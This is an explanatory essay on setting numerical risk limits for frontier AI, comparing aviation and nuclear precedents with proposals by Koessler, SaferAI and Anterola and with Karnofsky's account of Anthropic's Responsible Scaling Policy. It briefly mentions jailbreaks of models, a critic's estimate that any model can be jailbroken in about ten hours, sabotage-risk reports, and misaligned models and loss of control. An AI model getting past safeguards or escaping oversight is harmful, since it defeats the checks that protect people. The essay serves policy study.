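Aviation regulators derived their limit of one in a billion per flight-hour from accident records. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each destroy it and divided that rate equally among them. The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each condition separately, and the total for all 100 was roughly what the industry had already achieved.

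Engineers also had a method for meeting the target. If a control system fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup fails equally often, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in ten billion. The calculation is wrong if one fault can disable both. That is a serious obstacle for AI, because a model that monitors another may have learned from much of the same data and miss the same problems.

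In nuclear power, the reactors came first, then a method of calculating risk, and then a numerical target. The United States had commercial reactors from the late 1950s, under rules that required particular features, such as containment buildings, and mostly did not mention probabilities. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, used fault trees and related methods to estimate the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission came under pressure to say how safe was safe enough.

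In 1986, the NRC set a goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident. Americans had about a 1-in-2,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the limit was about 1 in 2 million a year. A second goal applied the same percentage to deaths from cancer. Like Russell, the NRC worked from risks that people already lived with, but it could calculate whether a given plant met the goals. Even so, it used them to guide its rules and did not make them a condition of each licence.

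Russell could cite better precedents. In the early 1960s British regulators wanted automatic landing systems to cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings, before any airliner had landed automatically with passengers. The Trident did so in 1965, using three control channels so that two working ones could override a faulty one. In 1967 the British nuclear safety specialist F. R. Farmer proposed limits on how often a reactor could release a given amount of radioactive iodine, eight years before Rasmussen's study. In both cases the number came before a proven design. But engineers could already test components and work out how their failures would combine, and AI developers can't do the same for a model's aims.

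The best reply is that AI differs from the older industries, which could survive disasters and learn from them. Investigators could study a crashed airliner, and the NRC could rewrite its rules after Three Mile Island. Nobody could learn from human extinction afterwards, so anyone who wants a limit on that risk has to choose it without an accident record.

Regulators also imposed the burden of proof long before they set numerical targets. The US government was certifying aircraft designs by the late 1920s and licensed commercial reactors from the beginning. When regulators couldn't calculate a risk, they relied on cautious design rules. AI doesn't have an equivalent yet. Russell told the senators in 2023 that nobody understood the technology well enough to write a template for a reasonably safe system, as engineers can for a nuclear plant. For the most dangerous systems, the only cautious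 rule available may be not to build them until someone can write that template.

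## The view that risk limits should be turned into things that can be measured

Engineers can test whether a model can break into a computer network, but not whether its yearly chance of causing extinction is below 1 in 100 million. Some researchers would therefore keep a limit on risk, work out which test results are compatible with it, and have developers act on those results. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made an early case for this in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

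Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 per cent yearly chance that its model leads to a major attack on a power grid. The company would trace how such an attack could happen and estimate how good at hacking a model must be to push the chance above 1 per cent. Any model at that level would need extra safeguards. In 2024, companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to disaster, without asking how likely that was. Koessler and colleagues point out that this can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the model can't get access to it.

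### Informing a decision without determining it

Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk limit is useful even if a company makes its daily decisions using capability thresholds, because thresholds set on their own can be inconsistent. A company might accept a hundred times as much harm from hacking as from biological weapons without noticing, because it has never compared the two on one scale. A limit in deaths or dollars provides that scale. By setting one, a company also commits to acting on its risk estimates, and to deciding what is acceptable before it sees them. A regulator that sets a limit doesn't have to prescribe safeguards that may soon be out of date. Companies can look for better or cheaper ones, although the regulator then needs a lot of expertise to check their estimates.

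Koessler and colleagues' main argument against risk limits is that AI risk is extremely hard to estimate, partly because companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. AI also has so many uses that a regulator would have to specify which harms count. A strict limit rewards companies for producing low estimates, so the researchers suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack. Setting any limit also requires hard choices, such as how to value a life.

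Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, a risk threshold should inform decisions but not determine them. A company that crossed one might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run deeper tests. It could even keep a capability threshold that seems to allow too much risk, if it had good reason to think the risk estimate was unreliable. Nearly every estimate of AI risk is unreliable, so a company that wanted to release a model could usually find such a reason. Unlike Russell's approach, which counts uncertainty against the developer, this proposal lets it weaken the limit.

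### SaferAI's rule

SaferAI, which audited company frameworks, wants risk limits tied more closely to decisions. Its *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes a typical argument about whether a company's safeguards are good enough. One person thinks a scenario that could kill more than a million people is quite likely, while another puts the probability at about 5 per cent and finds that acceptable. They disagree partly about how much risk to accept, which no test of the model can settle. SaferAI argues that companies choose a risk tolerance whenever they set a capability threshold, whether or not they realise it.

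In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) set out SaferAI's method. It starts with a *risk tolerance*, another name for a risk threshold. One of their examples is at most a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This limit is loose, since it allows a 65 per cent chance of at least one such attack over ten years. They think regulators should set the tolerance, but want companies to publish their own until regulators do.

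The developer then builds risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm could happen, with an estimate for each step. Experts supply the estimates where data is missing. A panel might decide which hacking task a model would need to master before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. Success at that task becomes a *key risk indicator*, a measurable sign of danger. A *key control indicator* is a measurable sign of how well safeguards work, such as how many requests get past them each month.

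The risk models link the tolerance to the two indicators. A developer that knows the tolerance and how dangerous its model is can work out the minimum level of control it needs. If it can't improve its controls, it can work out the most dangerous model it may build. Campos and colleagues give an example with fictional numbers. If a model scores 60 per cent on the hacking test Cybench, its developer must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of causing $500 million in damage below 1 per cent. If it can't reach that level, it must pause development.

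Campos and colleagues also compare the tolerance to a budget. A developer could, for example, allocate most of it to coding ability, accepting more risk from hacking than from other misuse. *CENTRY* (2026), a newer proposal, would set a separate risk limit for each component of an AI system and keep updating risk estimates as people use the system.

An advantage of SaferAI's method is that developers decide how much control they need before choosing how to achieve it, so they can judge a combination of safeguards by one number. But setting the required level doesn't give developers a way to reach it. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so developers would mostly have to limit what their models can do.

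For loss of control, one indicator Campos and colleagues suggest is the percentage of a model's components that researchers can reverse-engineer, but nobody knows what percentage would be enough. If the rule were applied strictly, development would therefore have to stop, much as it would under Russell's limit. But because no method can yet give strong assurance that a dangerously capable model is safe, Campos and colleagues ask developers only for credible plans to create such a method.

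### From a limit to a required safeguard

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to AI misuse. They wanted minimum thresholds that were the same for every company and that outsiders could check. Their formula for the expected harm from one type of attack is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. AI's contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all types of attack.

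In an invented example, criminals without AI make 10,000 attempts a year at some kind of fraud, 1 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. With AI, they make 15,000 attempts and 1.2 per cent succeed, so the expected harm rises by $80 million to $180 million. If the tolerated increase is $50 million, safeguards have to prevent at least the other $30 million, or 37.5 per cent of the added harm.

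The developer now knows how effective its safeguards must be, but not how to build them. Blocking 37.5 per cent of requests from criminals probably wouldn't be enough, because they could rephrase a blocked request and try again.

The answer is also very sensitive to the inputs. If the success rate with AI is 1 per cent, AI adds exactly $50 million and the developer needs no safeguards. If it is 1.5 per cent, AI adds $125 million and safeguards have to remove 60 per cent of that. Few people could estimate the success rate of a new kind of fraud to within half a percentage point.

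The formula gives an expected loss, which can be the same for a thousand small frauds as for one rare disaster. Koessler and colleagues found that when regulators limit deaths, they more often set several pairs of likelihood and severity. The formula also works best when there are many attempts to count, so it is hard to apply to an AI system escaping human control, which might happen only once.

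### Hacking, biology and AI research

Anterola and colleagues began their hacking calculation by estimating that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack and estimated how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add to each. For phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI and 16 million more with it. If 12 per cent of the extra attempts succeed and each costs the victim $10,000, AI adds $19.2 billion a year in losses. Across all ten types, they estimated that the model would add $67.9 billion a year if the public could use it through its developer's servers.

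The total depends heavily on who can use the model:

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $136 billion |
| The public, through the developer's servers | $68 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compared these figures with a benchmark of $1 billion a year. To get below it, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows, since 1 divided by 67.9 is about 0.015. They present this as a target for auditors to check and don't claim that any company's safeguards meet it.

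The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, which uses it for property damage in a single incident, not as a limit on a yearly total. So the calculation still lacks a tolerance that someone with authority has chosen.

Most of the other inputs are guesses, as Anterola and colleagues say. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they had no measurements of how much each restriction on access helps. For break-ins at large companies, they used a success rate of 60 per cent, because Mythos Preview had completed an attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. When they multiplied estimates for the separate stages of such an attack, they got 8.4 per cent. They also left out the help that AI gives defenders. If that help cancelled three quarters of the added harm from the less sophisticated attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

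Their firmest conclusion is that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. Even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion, AI adds $13.6 billion. But on their original assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, nearly all of it through phishing, fraud, common malware and ransomware against small businesses. Since much weaker models would also exceed the $1 billion limit, it does little to distinguish unusually dangerous ones. Nor could anyone confirm afterwards that a developer had met the limit, because a rise of $1 billion would be too small to detect in an estimate that is uncertain by hundreds of billions.

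Anterola and colleagues propose requiring extra safeguards once a model can complete all 32 steps of the simulated attack within a fixed computing budget, which no model did before 2026. They don't base this threshold on the dollar figures above. They rejected Cybench, the test in SaferAI's example, because the best models already scored about 93 per cent.

A shared threshold of this kind could be useful. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classed the model as High under its own policy and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic's policy had no hacking threshold for it to trigger. Still, the proposed threshold marks a jump in ability and doesn't follow from a limit on risk, so companies could have chosen it without the formula.

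Anterola and colleagues found no defensible number for biological risk. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm are all hypothetical. By contrast, researchers can count real break-ins and use them to correct a bad estimate of hacking risk.

Most existing tests also measure knowledge and planning, although the main barrier is the practical work. Suppose, to invent numbers again, that a novice has a 50 per cent chance of planning a biological attack correctly and then a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting through the practical work. A model that made the planning certain to succeed would raise the overall chance only from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000.

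Anthropic has run trials that cover more of the process. Participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. A later model seemed slightly less helpful, but the trials were small, so these differences may be due to chance. Anterola and colleagues sketch a threshold that would count only help with the practical stages. Their work identifies what researchers should measure next, but nobody has yet produced the expert estimates the threshold needs.

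Automated AI research has no precedent, so they started from the companies' existing thresholds rather than trying to estimate harm. OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold speed-up lasting several months, which they took to mean three. A company would then make 15 months' worth of progress in three months, a gain of one year. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which also gains one year if it lasts a year. They proposed the fivefold version as a minimum for all companies and measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

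By this measure, Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before it presented Mythos Preview, or about 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast, which is below the fivefold threshold. An advantage of this calculation is that others can repeat and dispute it. The increase was also more than Anthropic's doubling, but only over about four months and without proof that AI caused it. The fivefold figure reflects what companies had already accepted, not how much acceleration would be safe. None of the three areas yet has a working threshold derived from a limit on risk.

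### Whether a rough estimate is better than none

Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. For example, a total of $67.9 billion looks precise even when the figure it is based on could be five times the true value or half of it.

SaferAI answers that nuclear engineers' early risk estimates were poor too. Because experts had to publish their methods, outsiders could criticise them, and both the estimates and the reactors improved. SaferAI has tried to start the same process for AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts give three estimates for each uncertain quantity, and a computer then draws many combinations of values to produce a range of possible harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to hacking. Anterola and colleagues built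 on both papers, but calculated single figures and left the ranges for later.

In about two years, the idea of deriving thresholds from a risk limit has led to new research, mostly on measuring risk and hardly any on reducing it. This measurement work is still at an early stage. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk and linking it to what models can do. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that experts don't agree on what that is.

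Nuclear engineers could also check their estimates against real pump and valve failures, but AI researchers have no similar data on biological attacks or loss of control.

### The moving baseline

Even with perfect data, the risk a model adds, which researchers call *marginal risk*, would still depend on the baseline. In the invented fraud example, with its $50 million limit, suppose each new model adds $40 million to the harm that the previous one made possible. Every model passes if its developer compares it with the one before, even though AI has added $400 million in harm after ten models. If the developer instead compares each model with a world without AI, the second one fails, because the added harm has reached $80 million.

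*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks explicitly or implicitly compared their models with competitors'. OpenAI's framework allowed it to reduce safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, to remain more protective than the other developer, and to make the change only if the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed something similar only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. By October 2024, its policy required only that a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

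The argument for these clauses is sensible. If criminals can get the same help from a less protected model, extra safeguards on another one achieve little. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument for downloadable models that only match what is already cheap and easy to get. It adds that comparing models on the day of release isn't enough, because people can later retrain a downloaded model and weaken its protections.

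Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply the argument reliably. A company often can't see what safeguards a competitor has, and may underestimate them. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people who use poorly protected models, so a second careless company adds to the harm. And if one company cuts its safeguards, several others may follow. Stelling and colleagues objected to a similar clause in Microsoft's framework because it makes the company's tolerance for risk depend on how much others accept.

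A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones, so standards should stay the same or rise. Under the AI companies' clauses, by contrast, the least careful developer can lower the standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more people.

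One solution is to use a fixed baseline. OpenAI does this in one part of its framework, which compares a model's help with biological weapons to that of tools available in 2021. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state whether their baseline includes existing AI models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that if the baseline includes them, total risk could grow exponentially as companies release more models.

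A fixed baseline would stop one company's risk from gradually rising, but it wouldn't limit the industry's total. If five companies each added $50 million of harm, each would meet the limit in the example, but together they would add $250 million. Someone would have to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among the companies. Anterola and colleagues found that no existing law or institution could enforce even a single threshold shared by all the companies.

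## The view that goals should be ambitious but achievable

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming, who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War, was critical of numerical goals. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986) he wrote that the goals managers set for a company "without a method, are a burlesque". One of his examples was a plan to cut the cost of warranty claims by 10 per cent in a year.

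Deming often demonstrated the problem with a box of beads, a fifth of them red to represent defects. Volunteers playing factory workers scooped out 50 beads at a time and got about ten red ones on average, however hard they tried. If a manager demanded five or fewer, they would meet the target by luck about one time in twenty, and the manager might praise the lucky ones and blame the rest. The results would reliably improve only if someone took red beads out of the box, which the workers had no way to do.

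In a later book, *The New Economics* (1993), Deming made an exception for "facts of life", such as a rate of defects that would ruin the company. Russell's limit could be such a fact. If people can't accept a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 100 million, that is true whether or not anyone knows how to keep the risk that low. The limit would become the kind of goal Deming disliked if someone gave it to a team of engineers as this year's objective.

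### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Holden Karnofsky came to a similar view of AI safety policies after helping to invent them. In 2023 he worked with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, on the idea that developers should say in advance which safeguards they will need before training or releasing more capable models. Anthropic adopted the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Karnofsky joined the company full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite that became version 3.0 in February 2026.

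In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explained what he thought had gone wrong with the earlier versions. He was judging his employer's policy and defending a change he had sought for a year, and outsiders can't check most of what he reports about the company. But much of it is unflattering to Anthropic and to his own earlier work.

Anthropic's old policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have the next level's safeguards in place. A deployment standard covered misuse, and a security standard covered theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels", but it gave no number for "acceptable".

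Karnofsky wanted such policies to work as *forcing functions*, public requirements that make an organisation put effort into something it would otherwise neglect. A company that has said it needs a safeguard will be embarrassed not to have it. He also hoped regulators would adopt practices that companies had already tried. He says getting one company to stop on its own was never a main aim.

### Jailbreaks, stolen weights and state hackers

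ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Its deployment standard required Anthropic to make such models hard to jailbreak, and Karnofsky believes the company would not have made them as resistant without something like the policy. Largely because of pressure from the policy, researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers.

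Much of the remaining work was coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with complaints when the classifiers blocked harmless questions, decided which customers to exempt, and got the partners who sell access to Anthropic's models to run the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities, but because the company's leaders had publicly declared the goal, anyone whose decision endangered it could expect to be challenged.

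Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth the effort. A critic who replied beneath his essay doubts that it was a success, and estimates that people can jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours' work, which the critic considers a minor delay for someone building a biological weapon. The critic reports spending only about five hours on the question. The goal had no number attached, so it is hard to settle whether Anthropic met it.

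The ASL-3 security standard had a more mixed effect, because staff understood it in two incompatible ways. Some thought they had to stop even a sophisticated engineer with authorised access from stealing the model weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought the standard didn't require protection against such insiders. He says Anthropic probably met this less demanding version even without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its network. (The weights take up so much space that the limit makes them hard to steal quickly.) The work built up the company's security capacity, but Karnofsky worries that it took effort away from many duller improvements that protect against more kinds of attack.

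Anthropic resolved the ambiguity in May 2025, the same month it activated the ASL-3 protections and the requirement began to matter. According to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders from the standard, whereas the previous text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company called this a minor revision. The change also brought the requirement closer to what was feasible.

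The old policy had little detail on ASL-4 and ASL-5, but staff generally took them to require protecting the model weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then except to pause development, perhaps for years, or to restrict the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. Staff no longer worked with the urgency they had brought to ASL-3. They could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

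Karnofsky also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not reached the thresholds, since the alternative was to stop. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Two weeks before version 3.0 came out, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research. It acknowledged that reaching the threshold was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Pressure can affect a judgement this subjective without anyone noticing. Crossing the threshold would have required a written case about the dangers of misaligned models, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage even though it had concluded that the model had not crossed it.

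The research institute RAND had already described what defending against states would take. In a 2024 report, it graded the security of model weights by the attackers a developer could probably withstand:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations, in their standard operations |
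| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, in their top-priority operations |

RAND's example of an attack at the highest level involves about a thousand experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. Karnofsky quotes RAND's statement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. RAND still listed the measures for SL5 in detail while saying that no company could implement them all, so an unachievable standard can be specific.

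Anthropic never set a standard for hacking by AI models. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy listed hacking as an ability to investigate but didn't define a level that would require stronger safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped it, about two months before Claude Mythos Preview. A company that waits until it can define a good threshold may still not have one when models gain the ability.

### How far the lesson applies to numbers

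Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. He says he runs a faster 5K when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record. He adds that a goal should be "robustly beneficial", so that it still looks like a good use of effort if circumstances change.

In his view, the old goals failed these tests because he and others had based them on what would make the risk low. He had assumed that companies would object to anything they couldn't do, or that some of it would turn out to be possible after all. He hadn't expected people to treat the policies as promises that were very hard to revise.

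The ASL standards described safeguards without attaching probabilities, so his experience is only indirect evidence about numerical targets. The lack of a known way to meet the standards is the problem that applies most directly to them. An engineer told to get the yearly risk of extinction below 1 in 100 million has no better idea of where to start than one told to keep out state-backed hackers. A numerical target could worsen the pressure on assessments, because an expert can change a probability estimate tenfold by changing one assumption.

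A number might have prevented the confusion over ASL-3 security, though. If the standard had specified ten professional hackers with $1 million and an employee's password, staff would have known whether insiders counted. But numbers can be ambiguous too. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that could compress two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic explained in version 3.1 that it meant progress. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which better algorithms and more computing power together normally increase effective scale ninefold each year. At double the rate, effective scale would grow 81-fold in one year, as much as it normally would in two.

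The first version of the policy contained a closer parallel to a risk target: a sixfold margin in model scale, which Anthropic's tests were supposed to leave so that it would be warned well before a model became dangerous. In October 2024, after the number had been in place for about a year, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin and that its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and changed the policy to acknowledge the problem.

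Karnofsky's evidence comes from a few goals at one company, and those goals differed in more than achievability. ASL-3 applied to models that Anthropic was about to sell, so meeting the standard had a quick commercial reward. ASL-4 was further away, and the policy had much less detail about it.

It can also be hard to know in advance what is achievable. Anthropic announced Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025, more than a year after it adopted a policy that called for jailbreak resistance. Karnofsky says only that the goal "turned out" to be achievable. If Anthropic had set only goals it knew how to reach in 2023, it might have left out jailbreak resistance, which he now considers the policy's best success.

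### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's old policy used one set of requirements to recommend what would make AI safe worldwide, to assess the company's own models and to push its staff to improve safeguards. Version 3.0 separated these purposes. It turned the requirements for low risk into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The company now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its own models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It sets out its plans for better safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap of "ambitious but achievable" goals.

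The difference between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do is clearest for AI that could automate the work of AI researchers. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong case that even well-resourced states couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require security at around RAND's SL4. Anthropic's own plan is to complete some experimental security projects, monitor its development work closely, improve its tests and publish what it finds. So the policy still describes what Anthropic thinks low risk would require, but the company no longer promises to stop until it meets those requirements.

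Anthropic does promise to delay in one situation. If it has a model at this level, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back development and deployment until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise lapses if the company stops believing that it has a significant lead.

Anthropic and Karnofsky emphasize different reasons for the change. In the policy, Anthropic attributes it to a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Karnofsky agrees that pausing alone would usually be a mistake, but says the revision was mainly about fixing design flaws. He doesn't think better coordination between companies could solve the problem of the race, because some competitors would see a rival's pause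 as an opportunity.

Later versions made smaller changes:

- Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified the threshold for AI research and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it.
- Version 3.2, later that month, gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.
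- Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and the rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports.
- Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current in early December.

By August, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company had also changed its rules on which dates Risk Reports cover and what it may leave out of the public versions. None of the revisions restored the general promise to stop.

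### A roadmap of dated goals

The roadmap relies on the prospect of embarrassment to hold Anthropic to its goals. Anthropic publishes the goals, shows all full-time employees an unredacted version, and reports on whether it has met them. It says it will try not to make a goal easier simply because it couldn't achieve it. Karnofsky says the planners asked the people who would do the work whether it was feasible, and tried to imagine circumstances in which they would regret the commitment.

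By early December 2026, Anthropic had closed seven goals, including two that replaced an earlier one. The table uses the archive of closed goals in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report on customer data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished on 29 March |
| Start one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Two under way by 2 April |
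| Study a research environment with extreme security | 15 May, moved to 30 September 2026 | Not stated | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Prototype a way to verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Not stated | Finished |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Not stated | Recorded as finished on 8 July |
| Check that Claude's training and behaviour fit its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
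| Build a better jailbreak-finding system than its outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks through a bug bounty, and its goal was to match or exceed the combined efforts of everyone who took part. It built an automated system and compared it with the bounty results on eight questions about biological weapons, using three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. The system took one or two days, while the outsiders took weeks or months.

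When setting this goal, Anthropic called it a research problem with a technical path that should succeed, which is close to what Karnofsky means by ambitious but achievable. The result does not show how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered or how quickly Anthropic can block the ones it finds. Anthropic also graded its own result, although it had chosen the comparison in advance.

Anthropic came closest to missing the constitution goal. Its constitution sets out how it wants Claude to behave, and the goal included checking a sample of training data against that document, examining the model's internal workings, and testing the company's methods on deliberately misaligned models. Anthropic did less of this testing than it had intended. It also stopped running the data check routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Ending a redundant routine check is a good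 example of the flexibility Karnofsky wanted, but retiring the whole goal left the October roadmap with no dated goal for alignment, the problem of making sure that a model doesn't cause harm of its own accord. Anthropic said it needed more time to work out which goals would be most effective.

Anthropic said it moved the deadline for the high-security environment because it wanted to put the resources into broader security improvements first. In May, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon. An early judgement that something isn't feasible can also be wrong, and a company that kept only its most achievable goals might have abandoned this work.

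Five goals were still open in the October version of the roadmap, and none had come due by early December. Anthropic (2026) planned to automate its investigations of cyberattacks and monitor all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, and to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. But Anthropic also says in the roadmap that AI might be able to automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so the models that most need protecting may arrive before the main security goal is due.

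The other two goals concern policy. By 15 December, Anthropic was to propose how governments could support independent evaluators working inside AI companies. By 15 January 2027, it was to publish a policy framework for controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it had decided not to, so it would miss this goal only by publishing nothing. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for slower gains in capability. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

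Most of the roadmap's goals are things to publish or build, which are much easier to check than a level of risk. None of them sets a target for reducing risk, and Anthropic could complete all of them without knowing whether the chance of a catastrophe had gone up or down.

### Whether achievable goals are enough

Goals that companies choose because they can reach them may still leave an unacceptable level of risk. Russell would not accept a list of feasible improvements as a substitute for meeting the limit.

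Karnofsky accepts that voluntary policies alone can't make the risk low. He wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". He argues that a rigid demand with a small benefit could lead staff to satisfy its wording while ignoring its purpose, and could turn people against safety work in general. He also thinks modest improvements are worth having, because he doesn't believe disaster is nearly certain unless developers adopt dramatically better safeguards.

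Suppose the chance of extinction over the next century is 10 per cent, and achievable safeguards would reduce it to 8. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would fall by 160 million, an enormous benefit. But the average yearly risk would fall only from about 105,000 times Russell's looser limit to about 83,000 times. Both sides can accept these figures. Karnofsky's approach makes sense if less careful companies would otherwise build the same systems, while Russell's makes sense if governments could stop every company from building them.

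Karnofsky also argues against stopping alone because of what he calls the "grey zone". A developer may be unable to show that its model is safe long before anyone can show that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, despite running a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic paused in that situation, most people would conclude that it was raising a false alarm, and competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

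This is a serious argument against expecting one company's pause to set off political action, but a weaker one against regulation, since a regulator could require all developers to stop in the grey zone. Karnofsky and Anthropic recommend that governments make developers argue that their systems are safe. Karnofsky hopes that regulators will at least require practices that companies have already shown to be feasible, but if companies only adopt feasible goals, regulation based on their practices is unlikely to include the stronger requirements.

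### Whether a promise that can be withdrawn is worth anything

The critic who replied to Karnofsky had a more personal complaint. Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company, and some had said that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. The critic had told them that such protection was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. Many dismissed this prediction, which turned out to be roughly correct.

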